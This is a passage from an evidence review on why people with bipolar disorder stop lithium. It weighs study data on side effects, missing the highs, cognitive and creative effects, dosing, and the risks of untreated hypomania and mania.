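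A German trial gives some support to the view that attitudes to treatment matter more than the number of side effects. The trial randomly assigned 171 people with bipolar disorder to lithium or carbamazepine, and Kleindienst and Greil followed them for up to two and a half years. The patients filled in a questionnaire about their illness and treatment at the start, when they were stable and before any of them dropped out. Sixty-one later did. Doctors gave non-compliance as the reason more often than any other, for 12 of the 22 who left the lithium group and 15 of the 39 who left the carbamazepine group.

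In the lithium group, patients who trusted the drug and their doctor, and who didn't expect treatment to harm them, stayed longer. In the carbamazepine group, these attitudes made no clear difference. The average side effect score that doctors recorded had almost no relation to dropping out in either group (correlations of 0.05 and −0.04). Patients' attitudes at the start were related to how much side effects bothered them, so two people with the same tremor might rate it differently depending on whether they trusted the treatment.

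None of the questionnaire's seven dimensions was specifically about the highs, so the trial tests the claim only indirectly. People whose latest episode was manic or mixed made up 18% of those who left lithium and 36% of those who stayed. One might expect the opposite if people left to get their highs back, but only 22 people left and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### What doctors write in the records

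Questionnaires reach only people who agree to answer them. Medical records cover many more patients but contain only what a doctor chose to write down.

Öhlund and colleagues reviewed the records of patients in Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost region, from 1997 to 2013. Of 873 people treated with lithium for bipolar or schizoaffective disorder (a related illness that combines mood episodes with psychosis), 468 (54%) stopped at least once with the intention of stopping for good. The researchers found at least one reason for 561 stops, and often more than one. Side effects contributed to 62% of these stops, reasons the researchers classed as psychiatric to 44%, and other physical health reasons to 12%. The most common side effects were diarrhoea, tremor, weight gain, signs of kidney trouble, and thirst and passing a lot of urine. In 21% of the stops, the patient or doctor thought lithium wasn't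 working well enough.

None of the categories is "missing highs". The nearest is "feeling subjectively well", which accounts for 26 stops, or 4.6%. Men stopped for this reason three times as often as women. But feeling well is different from missing the highs, because someone who feels well may think the illness is over. Emotional blunting, which might include the loss of the highs, accounts for another 31 stops. Patients initiated 29 of those, which suggests that blunting matters more to them than to doctors.

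Truedson and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the Norrbotten study, used nearly the same categories. They searched the records of a large mental health trust in South London for people who had stopped lithium at least three times between 2012 and 2022, and found 123 among 2,888 eligible patients. They classed 77%, 73% and 72% of the first, second and third stops as psychiatric, and only 20% to 26% as due to physical side effects. This appears to contradict the Swedish result.

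Much of the contradiction comes from how each team handled stops with no reason in the notes. The Swedish team left them out, while the London team counted them as psychiatric, assuming that doctors would have noted any physical side effect. So about half of all stops in the London study fall in the category "strongly suspected but not further specified". This could mean that the patient had simply stopped taking the tablets, or had stopped coming to the clinic without a referral elsewhere.

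The assumption overstates how complete the doctors' notes were. Truedson and colleagues acknowledge that patients may find diarrhoea or frequent urination too embarrassing to mention, and that staff may not ask about reasons when they discharge someone after a relapse. Without the unexplained stops, there are 65 recorded reasons for the first stop. Ten of those are fear of side effects, which the London team classed as psychiatric. Adding them to the 24 for actual physical side effects gives 34 out of 65, or just over half, which is much closer to the Norrbotten figure.

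Neither team had a code for missing highs, so a wish to get them back would have to be somewhere else in the records. These are the likeliest places:

| How the reason was recorded | Norrbotten, all stops with a known reason (Öhlund and colleagues) | South London, first stops (Truedson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling subjectively well | 26 | 6 |
| Refusing medication | 34 | 5 |
| Not agreeing with the diagnosis | 6 | 5 |
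| Emotional blunting, or sedation and numbness | 31 | 5 |
| No reason given, illness suspected | not counted | 63 |
| Total | 97 of 561 (17%) | 84 of 123 (68%) |

In Norrbotten, missing the highs could account for at most about 17% of the stops, and only if every patient in these four groups stopped for that reason, which is very unlikely. Including the 28 stops with no known reason raises the limit to 21%. The London limit of 68% is too high to be informative, because most of the people it counts had no recorded reason for stopping.

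Even the Swedish limit applies only to reasons recorded in the notes. A patient who missed being high might have told his doctor about the diarrhoea instead because it seemed a more respectable complaint, and the records would look the same. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a doctor who shares the view of the clinicians in Pope and Scott's study may assume that a patient wanted the highs and write "refusing medication" without asking. Records do show fairly well how often people stop and who decides. In London, patients initiated 83% of first stops, and doctors made three-quarters of the first decisions to start again.

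The London results also come from an unusual group. Eighty per cent had bipolar I or schizoaffective disorder, and everyone included had to have stopped, come back and stopped again, at least three times. Someone with mild hypomanias who gave up lithium once and was content would not have been included.

### What other studies have found

*Mapping modifiable determinants of medication adherence in bipolar disorder* (Prajapati, Dima and colleagues, 2021) offers the broadest collection of reasons. It reviewed 57 studies with 32,894 participants for factors that helped or hindered people in taking their drugs and could be changed within days or weeks. Side effects came up in 49% of the studies, beliefs about the drugs' benefits or harms in 36%, and the belief that medication wasn't needed in 25%. Knowledge of the illness, support or opposition from family and clinicians, forgetfulness, fear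 of addiction and denial of illness were also common. Missing the highs is not one of the frequent themes the review describes, though it may be part of a broader one, such as beliefs about the drugs' effects.

These percentages count studies, not patients. A reason given by 2% of a study's patients counts as much as one given by 60%, and a reason that no researcher asked about can appear only if patients brought it up themselves. So the review is a good guide to what researchers have found, but not to how many people stop for each reason.

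Prajapati and colleagues also compared patients' accounts with clinicians'. Patients' reasons covered 11 of the 14 areas in the reviewers' scheme, while clinicians' covered six. Only patients mentioned forgetting, denying the illness, or fearing addiction. The reviewers conclude that clinicians may not appreciate the full range of reasons, which fits Pope and Scott's result. But 53 studies included patients' views and only five included clinicians', and that difference alone would probably produce a wider range of reasons from patients.

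The newest studies haven't filled this gap. Bartoli and colleagues studied which kinds of people don't take their medication as prescribed, and Truedson and colleagues studied what doctors recorded. Testing whether people stop because they miss the highs would require a study that follows them from their first prescription, includes those who leave and don't come back, and has someone other than the prescribing doctor ask about the highs separately from side effects, dullness and feeling well.

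### How large the group may be

Without such a study, any figure is a rough guess. The Norrbotten data are probably the best basis for one, because they cover a whole region and leave out unexplained stops. Four groups of stops there might include people who wanted the highs back. These groups total 97 stops, which is about 11% of the 873 people who took lithium, even if each stop was by a different person. Most people who refuse medication or feel well without it probably have some other reason, so the true share is likely to be well below 11%.

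The share is larger among the 334 stops that patients initiated, since doctors don't stop lithium because a patient misses being high. Of these, 95 (28%) fall into one of the four groups. If a third to a half of the 95 were mainly about the highs, which is a guess, that would be roughly one in ten to one in seven patient-initiated stops. More people may miss the highs without that deciding whether they stop, and quite a few of them could be among the patients in Pope and Scott's study who minded having their moods controlled.

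The share of people who stop because they miss the highs could be considerably higher among those the studies have mostly left out, such as people whose highs are mild and who stop early and don't return. They would also have the least reason to take the drug, so their choice would be the hardest for a doctor to argue with. But if a patient still comes to the clinic and her doctor has to guess why she stopped, side effects or her dislike of being someone who needs lithium would be better first guesses than the highs.

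## What does lithium do to ordinary feeling, thinking and creative work?

A patient who says that life on lithium has gone flat could mean several things. She may miss her highs, she may get less pleasure from ordinary things such as a good dinner or a friend's visit, or she may be thinking more slowly and struggling to find words. López-Jaramillo (2010) lists slowness, poor concentration and memory, and loss of creativity and verbal fluency among the complaints of patients on lithium. It matters which she means, because a lower dose might restore ordinary pleasure or verbal fluency, but losing the highs is an intended effect of the treatment.

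Mild depression and an underactive thyroid can cause the same complaints. Mogens Schou, a Danish psychiatrist who did much to establish lithium as a preventive drug, warns in *Lithium Prophylaxis* (1989) that doctors can mistake an underactive thyroid caused by lithium for a depressive relapse. His own patients developed about two new cases of underactive thyroid per 100 patient-years of treatment, and all of them responded to thyroid hormone.

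Healthy volunteers have no manic episodes to lose, so if lithium changes how they feel or think, the change can't come from missing the highs.

### A narrower range of mood

In 1977 Lewis Judd and colleagues in San Diego published the best-known study of this kind. According to Kripke, Judd and colleagues (1979), who studied the volunteers' sleep, 22 paid volunteers with an average age of 24 took lithium for 14 days and placebo for 14 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. On lithium they became more lethargic and lower in mood, felt more muddled and took less interest in other people. Their serum levels averaged 0.89 milliequivalents per litre, with a maximum of 1.3, so many of them were above the 0.8 at which Dunner expects more side effects. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people get used to the drug. But the study suggests that lithium can dull feeling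 in someone who has never been manic or hypomanic.

Folstein, Depaulo and Trepp (1982), in *Unusual Mood Stability in Patients Taking Lithium*, looked for a similar effect in patients. They had 124 psychiatric patients and 36 non-patients rate their mood every day for 30 days. Sixty-five of the patients had manic-depressive illness, were in an ordinary mood and had been on lithium for a long time. Their average rating was similar to that of the non-patients, but their ratings varied less.

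The lithium patients' ratings varied less on both of the researchers' measures. One was the standard deviation, which shows how widely the ratings spread around their average. The other was the average squared difference between one day's rating and the next. If one person alternates between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale and another between 48 and 52, both average 50, but the day-to-day measure is 400 for the first and 16 for the second. The two measures can disagree, since a mood that drifts slowly upwards for a month has a large standard deviation but small daily changes.

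These patients didn't report feeling worse than other people overall. They presumably had fewer very good and very bad days, and Folstein and colleagues note that people who are well may dislike this. The study is weakened because nobody measured the same patients before they took lithium. The researchers also chose patients who were in an ordinary mood, and such patients may be steadier than most even without lithium.

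It is unclear how many patients notice a flattening of feeling on lithium. About a tenth of those whom Schou and his colleagues followed had psychological complaints, including tiredness, poor memory and "grayness of life", but Schou wasn't sure that lithium had caused them. Researchers were slow to collect evidence on such complaints. Szmulewicz, Samamé and colleagues knew of no earlier review when they published theirs, *Behavioral and emotional adverse events of drugs frequently used in the treatment of bipolar disorders*, in 2016.

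### Slower thinking

Researchers have studied lithium's effects on memory and speed much more than its effects on feeling. Wingo, Wingo and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Lithium on Cognitive Performance*, pooled 12 studies that compared people on lithium with the same or similar people off it. Six were of healthy volunteers, who took the drug for two and a half weeks on average, and six were of patients, who had taken it for nearly four years on average. The studies included a little over 300 people. The review reports 539 because it counts most of them twice, once on lithium and once off it.

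The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A positive number means that people did worse on lithium.

| What the tests measured | Patients | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and recalling words | 0.29 (6 studies) | 0.09 (4 studies) |
| Producing word associations | 0.34 (2 studies) | 0.26 (1 study) |
| Speed of hand movements | 0.62 (2 studies) | −0.40 (1 study) |
| Attention | 0.22 (2 studies) | −0.17 (3 studies) |
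| Mental processing speed | 0.30 (1 study) | 0.13 (3 studies) |
| Planning and switching between tasks | 0.15 (2 studies) | 0.03 (2 studies) |

A difference of 0.29 means that the average patient on lithium recalls words about as well as someone at the 39th percentile off it. That is a small loss, though a lawyer or an actor might notice it. Only the effects on word recall and hand speed are clearly different from zero, and the effect on word associations is borderline. The largest effect is on tests such as finger tapping, so the best evidence that lithium slows people down concerns their hands. Tremor may be part of the reason.

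The volunteer studies had conflicting results. On a timed test of matching symbols to digits, Judd's volunteers did clearly worse on lithium (0.60), while those in another 1977 study, by Marini and Sheard, did clearly better (−0.56).

Bipolar disorder seems to affect thinking more than lithium does. Wingo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 39 studies in which people with the disorder, tested between episodes, did worse than healthy people by 0.43 to 0.81 standard deviations on memory and 0.62 to 0.79 on attention and processing speed. Their drugs may account for some of that gap. Even so, a patient who starts lithium after her first bad episode could easily blame the tablets for problems caused by the illness.

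Later studies have mostly had more favorable results for lithium. *Long-Term Lithium Therapy*, a 2023 review, describes Italian research in which only patients on other mood stabilizers had poorer visual memory and planning than healthy people. In *The association between lithium use and neurocognitive performance*, Burdick, Millett and colleagues (2020) tested 262 people with bipolar disorder and found no difference in cognitive performance between those taking lithium at the start and those not taking it. Eighty-eight people whose mood became stable on lithium alone then improved on tests of memory and mental flexibility.

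The study by Burdick and colleagues seems too weak to support their suggestion that lithium may help thinking. People do better on tests they have taken before, and they think better once they recover from an episode. The 88 were patients for whom lithium had worked, and the researchers report no comparison group for the follow-up. The comparison at the start was not randomized, so people whom lithium had dulled may already have stopped taking it. Still, the study makes a large loss of thinking ability unlikely for most patients.

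Any memory loss from lithium doesn't seem to grow over time. Engelsmann, Katz and colleagues, in *Lithium and Memory*, retested 18 patients after six years, and only one of ten memory scores had fallen, by too little to matter clinically. But the patients were already on lithium at the first test, so the study can't rule out a small loss when they started taking it.

### Word associations off lithium and on it again

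The clearest evidence that lithium affects the flow of ideas comes from taking patients off the drug and putting them back on it. In *Effects of lithium carbonate on associative productivity and idiosyncrasy in bipolar outpatients*, Shaw and colleagues (1986) tested 22 patients every week while they took lithium, during two weeks on placebo, and for two weeks after they resumed lithium. On placebo the patients wrote down more associations, and more unusual ones, and both changes reversed when they went back on lithium. Practice can't easily explain the reversal, because it would have kept the scores rising.

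Kocsis (1993), in *Neuropsychologic Effects of Lithium Discontinuation*, repeated the procedure with 46 patients who were in a normal mood and didn't know when their lithium had been stopped. Memory, tapping speed and the number of associations all improved off the drug. The effect seemed greatest in younger, less depressed patients with higher serum lithium levels.

Neither study can easily exclude another explanation. Stopping lithium makes a manic episode more likely, so some of these patients may have had more ideas off the drug because their thoughts were starting to race, even though their mood still counted as normal. If so, part of the apparent slowing on lithium is the absence of the highs.

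### Artists on lithium

A word association test is a long way from a novel. Schou asked working artists instead. In *Artistic Productivity and Lithium Prophylaxis in Manic-Depressive Illness* (1979) he reports the answers of 24 manic-depressive artists whose episodes lithium had prevented or made much milder:

- 12 said that they produced more than before
- 6 noticed no change
- 6 said that they produced less

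Four of the six artists who produced less on lithium stopped taking it for that reason, and two of them later went back to it. Some of the 12 who produced more thought their work was also better, because they could work steadily and with more discipline. Schou suggested that the effect depends on the severity and type of illness, individual sensitivity, and whether an artist habitually used manic episodes for work.

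This is compatible with the association tests, because an artist who has fewer ideas per hour but no longer loses four months a year to depression may well finish more paintings. But Schou included only artists for whom lithium had worked, so half is probably too high an estimate for artists in general. He also relied on the artists' own accounts of their output, although he could have counted exhibitions or publications.

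### How strong the link with creativity is

The idea that treatment endangers creative work also assumes that the disorder helped it. *Creativity and bipolar disorder* (Johnson, Murray and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the evidence and found the link between the disorder and creativity strongest for mild forms. In one study it describes, 43% of 30 writers at the Iowa Writers' Workshop had some form of bipolar disorder, against 10% of a comparison group, and bipolar II was more common among the writers than bipolar I. In another, people with cyclothymia (a long-lasting tendency to mild ups and downs) had greater lifetime creative achievements than people with bipolar I, who did no better than healthy people. Healthy relatives of people with bipolar disorder also did better than the patients.

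Such studies can't show how creative most people with the disorder are. An American population survey of 13,700 people included 84 with bipolar I. Researchers rated the creativity of each person's occupation from 0 to 100. The average was 4.54 for people with bipolar I and 3.07 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are so low because nearly everyone in both groups had an ordinary job. Biographies of famous artists are poor evidence too, because people with dramatic moods are more likely to have biographers, and some artists did their best work before they became ill.

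Forty-nine patients in remission did not score significantly higher than healthy people on a standard test of creative thinking, which measures the ability to invent varied solutions. Scores on such tests correlate only modestly, at about 0.30, with teachers' and peers' ratings of a person's creativity, and hardly at all with becoming famous. So the loss of associations on lithium is real, but it poorly predicts anyone's artistic future. Johnson and colleagues also point out that drive and years of hard work predict creative success, which fits what Schou's more productive artists said about steadiness.

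Without lithium, a painter with mild hypomanias suffers less damage from her illness than one with full manias, and she probably has more to lose by taking it.

### How much lithium

Doctors can try to reduce the dulling by lowering the dose. In 1979 Schou and his colleagues cut their patients' doses by about 30%, which lowered the average serum level from 0.85 to 0.68 mmol/L. Side effects became markedly rarer and milder, and Schou saw no notable loss of protection. The study compared earlier with later patients, so other changes in care may have contributed. Schou adds that for some patients a change of 0.1 or 0.2 mmol/L greatly affects their quality of life.

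A randomized trial by Alan Gelenberg and colleagues seemed to show that lower lithium levels are dangerous. They assigned 94 outpatients who had been well for at least two months to a standard level (0.8 to 1.0) or a low one (0.4 to 0.6). Patients in the low group were about 2.6 times as likely to relapse.

But many of the patients in the low group had been at the standard level before, and the trial's doctors halved their dose overnight, using capsules that looked the same. In 2002 other researchers reanalysed the results, taking each patient's earlier level into account. Patients whose level had dropped abruptly relapsed more often than those whose level stayed the same, and once the analysis allowed for the change, the level itself no longer predicted relapse. Patients who stayed at a low level did about as well as those who stayed at a standard one.

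The reanalysis doesn't prove that low levels are safe. It was planned after the trial was over, and the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. Patients already at a low level may have needed less lithium, although their recent history of episodes didn't suggest milder illness. Only five patients went from a low level to a standard one, and they also relapsed fairly often. The trial excluded people who couldn't tolerate a level of 0.6, so it provides little evidence about those who would most want a lower dose.

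If a patient would rather take nothing than go on feeling dull, her doctor can check her thyroid, ask about depression, and then lower the dose in small steps over weeks or months to see whether she feels better before she becomes ill. She could also change drugs, but that might not help. López-Jaramillo cites a comparison of lithium with five epilepsy drugs in which lithium ranked in the middle for its effects on thinking.

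None of this does much for someone who misses the highs themselves. A lower dose might let through an occasional hypomania, but a doctor who follows Dunner's approach might then raise it again. If the patient decides to stop altogether, the 2002 researchers recommend tapering lithium over at least two weeks, because stopping abruptly seems to bring on episodes that might not otherwise have happened.

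## Why do clinicians treat a mood that feels good?

Psychiatrists usually treat a good mood because of the harm it may bring, and rarely object to the happiness itself. Dunner, for example, treats a breakthrough hypomania because of what may follow it. Other clinicians cite suicide, debt, broken relationships, harm to the family and poor judgement. Some psychologists argue that the good feeling is itself a malfunction. The evidence for most of these reasons is stronger for mania than for hypomania, and for several it is also stronger for bipolar I than for bipolar II.

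### Whether hypomania turns into mania

DSM-5 estimates that 5% to 15% of people with bipolar II eventually have a manic episode, which changes their diagnosis to bipolar I. Studies that follow young people find higher rates. Alloy, Urošević and colleagues followed 201 college-age Americans for about four and a half years (*Progression along the Bipolar Spectrum*, 2011). Of the 144 who started with bipolar II, 17.4% developed bipolar I. Of the 57 who started with a milder condition, such as cyclothymia, 10.5% developed bipolar I and 42.1% developed bipolar II.

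Results for children and adolescents are similar or worse. *What Do We Know about the Long-Term Course*, a review of bipolar disorder that starts early in life, describes an American study in which 25% of those with bipolar II had moved to bipolar I after four years, though this was only 28 participants, so about seven people moved. In *Predictors of Transition from Child and Adolescent Bipolar Not Otherwise Specified*, a study of young patients over nearly four years, the share with bipolar I rose from 37.7% to 62.5%. Most of the increase came from patients whose symptoms had at first fallen short of both diagnoses and who developed bipolar I without first having bipolar II.

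Mild symptoms are a warning sign in families with the disorder too. In *Diagnostic Precursors to Bipolar Disorder in Offspring of Parents With Bipolar Disorder*, children of bipolar parents were, at any given time, about 7.6 times as likely to develop a full episode if they had already had a high too mild or short to count as one.

The worry about mania is therefore reasonable for a nineteen-year-old in her first hypomania, and even more so for someone who has already been manic. It is weaker for a fifty-year-old who has had the same two weeks of mild hypomania every spring for twenty years. Doctors are also not good at predicting which young patients will get worse. Psychotic symptoms were associated with less progression in the American study of children and adolescents, but with about twelve times the odds of progression in the other study.

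These rates are also per person, not per episode. A woman who is hypomanic twice a year for ten years and becomes manic once would count as someone who progressed, although about 19 of her 20 hypomanic episodes did not lead to mania. Her doctor needs the rate per episode to decide what to do about a current episode, and none of these studies provides it.

### Whether depression follows

Depression often follows mania. In *From fire to ashes*, Salmeron, Mena and colleagues (2025) followed 46 patients admitted to a Barcelona hospital with mania, and 17 of them (37%) had a depressive episode within six months of going home. The title echoes a theory of Athanasios Koukopoulos, a psychiatrist in Rome, that mania is the fire and depression its ashes. If he was right, treating mania early also prevents the depression that would follow.

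But in many patients the depression comes first. Tondo and colleagues (1998), in *Lithium Maintenance Treatment of Depression and Mania*, studied 317 patients at a clinic in Sardinia, 188 with bipolar I and 129 with bipolar II. Patients with bipolar II were 4.6 times as likely as those with bipolar I to have a usual sequence of depression, hypomania and then a well period. Patients with bipolar I were 5.7 times as likely as those with bipolar II to have a usual sequence of mania, depression and then a well period. According to *Bipolar Disorder*, a critique of how psychiatrists make the diagnosis, mania naturally follows a depression in about half of patients.

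If a woman with bipolar II has just come out of a depression into a hypomania, her doctor may be wrong to warn her that the hypomania will lead to a depression next month, because the depression that goes with it may have come first. He would be right that another depression is likely at some point. According to *Bipolar depression*, which draws on long-term studies of 3,582 patients, they were ill about 44% of the time even though they were in treatment. Depression made up 72% of that time, and 81% in bipolar II. In an American project that followed patients for over a decade, people with bipolar II had depressive symptoms in about half of all weeks and hypomanic symptoms in just over 1%.

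These figures are a strong reason to treat bipolar II, but they only justify suppressing the hypomanias if the hypomanias bring on the depressions. Most of them probably don't. Lamotrigine prevents depressions while doing little about highs, which would be odd if the highs were causing the depressions. Lithium, by contrast, has a clearer effect on mania than on depression. Settling how far Koukopoulos was right would take a trial in which doctors treat some hypomanias early, leave others alone and count the depressions afterwards.

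### Suicide

Merete Nordentoft and colleagues (2011) used Danish registers to follow people for up to 36 years after their first contact with psychiatric services. Of those with bipolar disorder, 7.8% of the men and 4.8% of the women died by suicide. Attempts are much more common. *A Prospective Comparison of Bipolar I and II Subjects* compared four groups, divided by type of bipolar disorder and by whether people were dependent on alcohol. Between 28% and 48% of each group had attempted suicide, and about four in five had thought about it.

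Very little of this suicide risk seems to come from euphoria. *Clinical course and need for hospital admission after lithium discontinuation* (Öhlund, Ott et al., 2019) describes a Finnish study of 177 patients over five years that found the highest rate of suicide attempts during mixed states. It also cites a study of 290 patients in which depressive symptoms were associated with more suicidal thoughts, and mixed symptoms with no further increase. So for someone who is purely happy, the danger of suicide lies mostly in later episodes. However, a third to a half of the highs that clinicians see include substantial depressive symptoms, and a patient who talks fast and laughs a lot may not mention them. A psychiatrist therefore has good reason to ask a cheerful hypomanic patient about suicide, though asking is a much smaller step than ending the mood.

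### Money, work and relationships

Kathryn Fletcher, Gordon Parker and colleagues (2013) asked 93 people with bipolar II about risks they had taken when hypomanic, such as spending large sums, heavy drinking or drug use, dangerous driving and unsafe sex. The consequences they described were mainly arguments, debts, guilt and shame. Yet fewer than a fifth agreed that hypomania should be treated because of these risks. They presumably thought that the good outweighed the bad, or that they could limit the damage some other way. The study relied on memory and had no comparison group, so it can't show how often an episode of hypomania ends in debt, or how much worse these people behaved than in an ordinary month.

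The best long-term evidence on work and social life comes from Lewis Judd and his colleagues, who followed 158 people with bipolar I and 133 with bipolar II for about 15 years, according to HealthDay. UC San Diego reports that Judd rated their functioning as poor during mania and major depression, fair during milder symptoms, and good when they had no symptoms. At the same level of severity, depression was at least as disabling as mania or hypomania. Judd's team reported that hypomanic symptoms too mild to count as an episode didn't disable people with bipolar II and might even have improved their functioning.

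Part of the difference between mania and hypomania follows from the definitions. If someone loses her job because of a hypomania, her doctor should call it mania, so the episodes still called hypomania can't look very harmful. An average over 15 years can also hide a single disaster. A man who functions well in eleven hypomanias, then remortgages his house and loses his savings in the twelfth, still has a good average.

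### Harm to other people

Mania often burdens relatives in ways the patient doesn't feel. Scientific American's *Mania May Be a Mental Illness in Its Own Right* describes Lindsey, a ski coach in Maine who has had manias since she was 18 and has never been depressed. During one, her father flew to New Mexico to bring her home. She ran away from him twice, the second time at a highway rest stop, and the police arrested her. Lindsey was euphoric throughout. She calls herself blessed with an illness that makes her happy, but feels selfish about what it does to her family.

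In a small 1981 survey by Steven Targum and colleagues, 53% of the spouses of people with bipolar disorder said they would not have married if they had known more about the illness, compared with 5% of the patients. The answers concern the whole disorder, including depressions, which are also hard on a marriage, so they don't show how much harm the highs did.

Violence by people with bipolar disorder is less common than the public may think. Seena Fazel and colleagues (2010) found that 8.4% of 3,743 Swedes with the disorder committed a violent crime after the diagnosis, compared with 3.5% of the general population. Most of the excess was among people who also misused alcohol or drugs. For the others, the odds were only about 1.3 times those in the general population. Rates were similar after manic and depressive episodes, so elevated mood doesn't seem to explain the excess.

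### Impaired judgement

A doctor might also argue that a patient who is high can't properly weigh any of these risks. This is hardly in doubt in full mania with delusions, but it is harder to establish in hypomania, because good moods make everyone a little careless. The psychologist June Gruber (2011), in *A Review and Synthesis of Positive Emotion and Reward Disturbance*, cites experiments in which ordinary people paid less attention to detail, relied more on stereotypes and made more errors of reasoning after researchers put them in a good mood.

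Marc Adida and colleagues (2011) tested judgement with a card game in which players draw from four decks, and the two that pay most per card lose money in the long run. They compared 150 healthy people with 167 people with bipolar disorder, of whom 45 were manic, 32 depressed and 90 in an ordinary mood. All three bipolar groups chose the losing decks more often than the healthy people, and to about the same degree. Manic patients apparently judge no worse in this respect than bipolar patients who are well, so a doctor couldn't use the game to dismiss what a patient wants when manic without also dismissing what she wants when well.

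A high probably does most damage through confidence, which the game doesn't measure. A man who would do nothing about a foolish business plan in an ordinary mood may sign a lease for it when he is hypomanic. The British guideline for bipolar disorder, which the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published in 2014 and has amended since, asks clinicians to advise people with mania or hypomania not to make important decisions until they have recovered. Someone who can follow that advice avoids much of the danger without a drug.

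### What the trials show

The harms of elevated mood justify treatment only to the extent that treatment prevents them. *Lithium for prevention of mood episodes in bipolar disorders* (Severus, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) pooled seven trials that compared lithium with placebo in 1,580 people. People taking lithium had a 34% lower risk of any new mood episode and a 48% lower risk of a manic episode. Their risk of a depressive episode was 22% lower, but that result depends on the statistical method and could be due to chance.

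How much this effect matters in practice depends on how often people relapse without lithium. Among Tondo's patients in Sardinia, 60.6% had a new episode within a year of the last one before they started lithium, and 36.2% did so while taking it. The study had no control group, but these figures fit the trials well. If 60 people in 100 would relapse within a year without lithium, a 34% reduction leaves about 40. So about 20 people avoid an episode that year because of the drug, 40 have one despite it, and 40 would not have had one anyway, but nobody can tell in advance which group a patient is in.

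The trials have some weaknesses. Joanna Moncrieff, a British psychiatrist, argued that early trials exaggerated lithium's benefit because the researchers took stable patients off it suddenly, and sudden withdrawal itself brings on episodes. Severus and colleagues therefore left out trials that started with patients who had been well on lithium for at least two months. But in the oldest trial they kept, from 1973, doctors had also stabilized the patients on lithium before giving some of them placebo. The largest trial took only people who had got well on quetiapine, and excluded anyone known to do badly on lithium. People on lithium were a third more likely than those on placebo to drop out for reasons other than a mood episode, but they were still more likely to complete a trial without an episode.

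A greater problem for this topic is that only two of the seven placebo trials studied bipolar II. They had 22 and 81 participants, some of whom took other drugs. The figures therefore come mostly from people who have already been manic.

The BALANCE trial, which John Geddes and colleagues published in 2010, compared lithium with valproate in 330 people with bipolar I. Everyone took both drugs for four to eight weeks, then researchers randomly assigned them to lithium, valproate or both for up to two years. New treatment for an emerging mood episode was needed by 54% of people on both drugs, 59% on lithium alone and 69% on valproate alone. Lithium did better than valproate, but the difference between the combination and lithium alone was too small to be conclusive. The trial had no placebo group, and participants knew which drugs they were taking. The protection can be modest, since more than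 half of people needed new treatment even on both drugs.

### What happens after stopping

Öhlund and colleagues studied 194 people in northern Sweden who had taken lithium for at least two years and then stopped. They compared each person's hospital admissions in the two years before stopping and the two years after.

| | Bipolar I or schizoaffective disorder | Bipolar II or other bipolar disorder |
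|---|---|---|
| Admissions before stopping | 33 | 53 |
| Admissions after stopping | 130 | 55 |
| Days in hospital before | 1,018 | 1,200 |
| Days in hospital after | 3,196 | 1,044 |
| Patients with more admissions after | 50% | 16% |
| Patients with fewer admissions after | 7% | 13% |

After patients stopped a mood stabilizer, admissions roughly quadrupled in the bipolar I group, for both manic and depressive episodes, but barely changed in the bipolar II group. About a third of each group was taking another mood stabilizer when they stopped, so a difference in other drugs can't explain the contrast.

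Öhlund and colleagues argue that severity can't explain it either, since each patient is compared with himself, but that isn't quite enough. Everyone in the study had managed two years of continuous treatment before stopping, and people tend to do worse after two fairly good years whatever they do. This could have inflated the increase in bipolar I. More of the patients with bipolar II had stopped because they thought lithium wasn't working, so they may have had little benefit to lose. Counting admissions also misses most hypomanias and many depressions, which can ruin a year without a hospital stay.

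Tondo and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about bipolar II. During lithium treatment, half of their bipolar II patients had a new episode within 100 months, compared with 17 months for bipolar I. Before treatment, the figure was eight months in both groups. But people usually start a drug when they are doing badly and keep taking it if they improve, so comparing patients before and during treatment probably overstates lithium's benefit. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the bipolar II patients still had an advantage for depression but not for hypomania. With so little evidence from randomized trials, it is still unclear how much lithium helps in bipolar II.

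### Whether lithium prevents suicide

Doctors have often told patients that lithium prevents suicide. In 2013 Andrea Cipriani and colleagues pooled the trials in bipolar disorder and depression and found far fewer suicides on lithium than on placebo, but there were very few deaths. Öhlund and colleagues describe a Swedish register study of 50,000 patients, who had fewer suicide-related events while taking lithium. The benefit appeared in bipolar II but not in bipolar I, whereas Öhlund and colleagues' own study found the reverse for admissions.

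Recent trials have not shown that lithium prevents suicide. Ira Katz and colleagues (2022) gave lithium or placebo to 519 American veterans with depression or bipolar disorder who had recently attempted suicide or come close to it. They stopped the trial early because it had no realistic prospect of showing a benefit. By then, 65 people on lithium and 62 on placebo had gone through another suicidal crisis. Most participants had depression, and their lithium levels averaged only about 0.5 mEq/L, so the trial is weaker evidence about people with bipolar I who take a full dose. In the same year, Nabi and colleagues pooled 12 newer trials with 2,578 participants. The suicide rate was 0.2% on lithium and 0.4% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

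In the Swedish study of people who stopped lithium, six patients harmed themselves in the two years before stopping and twelve did so in the two years after. The increase could be due to chance. A doctor can fairly say that lithium may lower the risk of suicide, but that possibility is weak support for insisting that a happy patient take it.

### Positive emotion persistence

The reasons so far concern what a mood leads to. Gruber has proposed that in bipolar disorder the good feeling itself works abnormally. In her account, which she calls positive emotion persistence, people with the disorder keep feeling good in situations that give them no reason to, and they have trouble coming back down.

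Gruber bases her argument on the function of emotions. Joy normally signals that things are going well, and it fades as the situation changes. Gruber notes that even very happy people without a disorder should be able to tone their happiness down when something sad or dangerous happens. Someone whose joy persists through a funeral has lost that flexibility. Lindsey, an extreme case, stayed euphoric while a prison guard pepper-sprayed her.

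In one experiment, Gruber and colleagues showed happy, sad, disgusting and neutral short films to students, some of whom had scored high on a questionnaire about risk of mania. The high-risk students reported more positive emotion than the others during every kind of film. They reported more joy and pride in particular, but not more compassion. They also had higher cardiac vagal tone, a measure of how the nervous system slows the heart, which some researchers treat as a sign of positive emotion. In another study, students at risk of mania were more likely to interpret a stranger's touch as expressing love.

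In one study, patients with bipolar disorder who were in an ordinary mood felt better than healthy people did when they looked at neutral photographs. Farmer and colleagues cheered up patients in remission and a healthy comparison group, and the patients stayed happier than the healthy group at each of four later checks. Patients also tend to dwell on good feelings after a success more than other people do.

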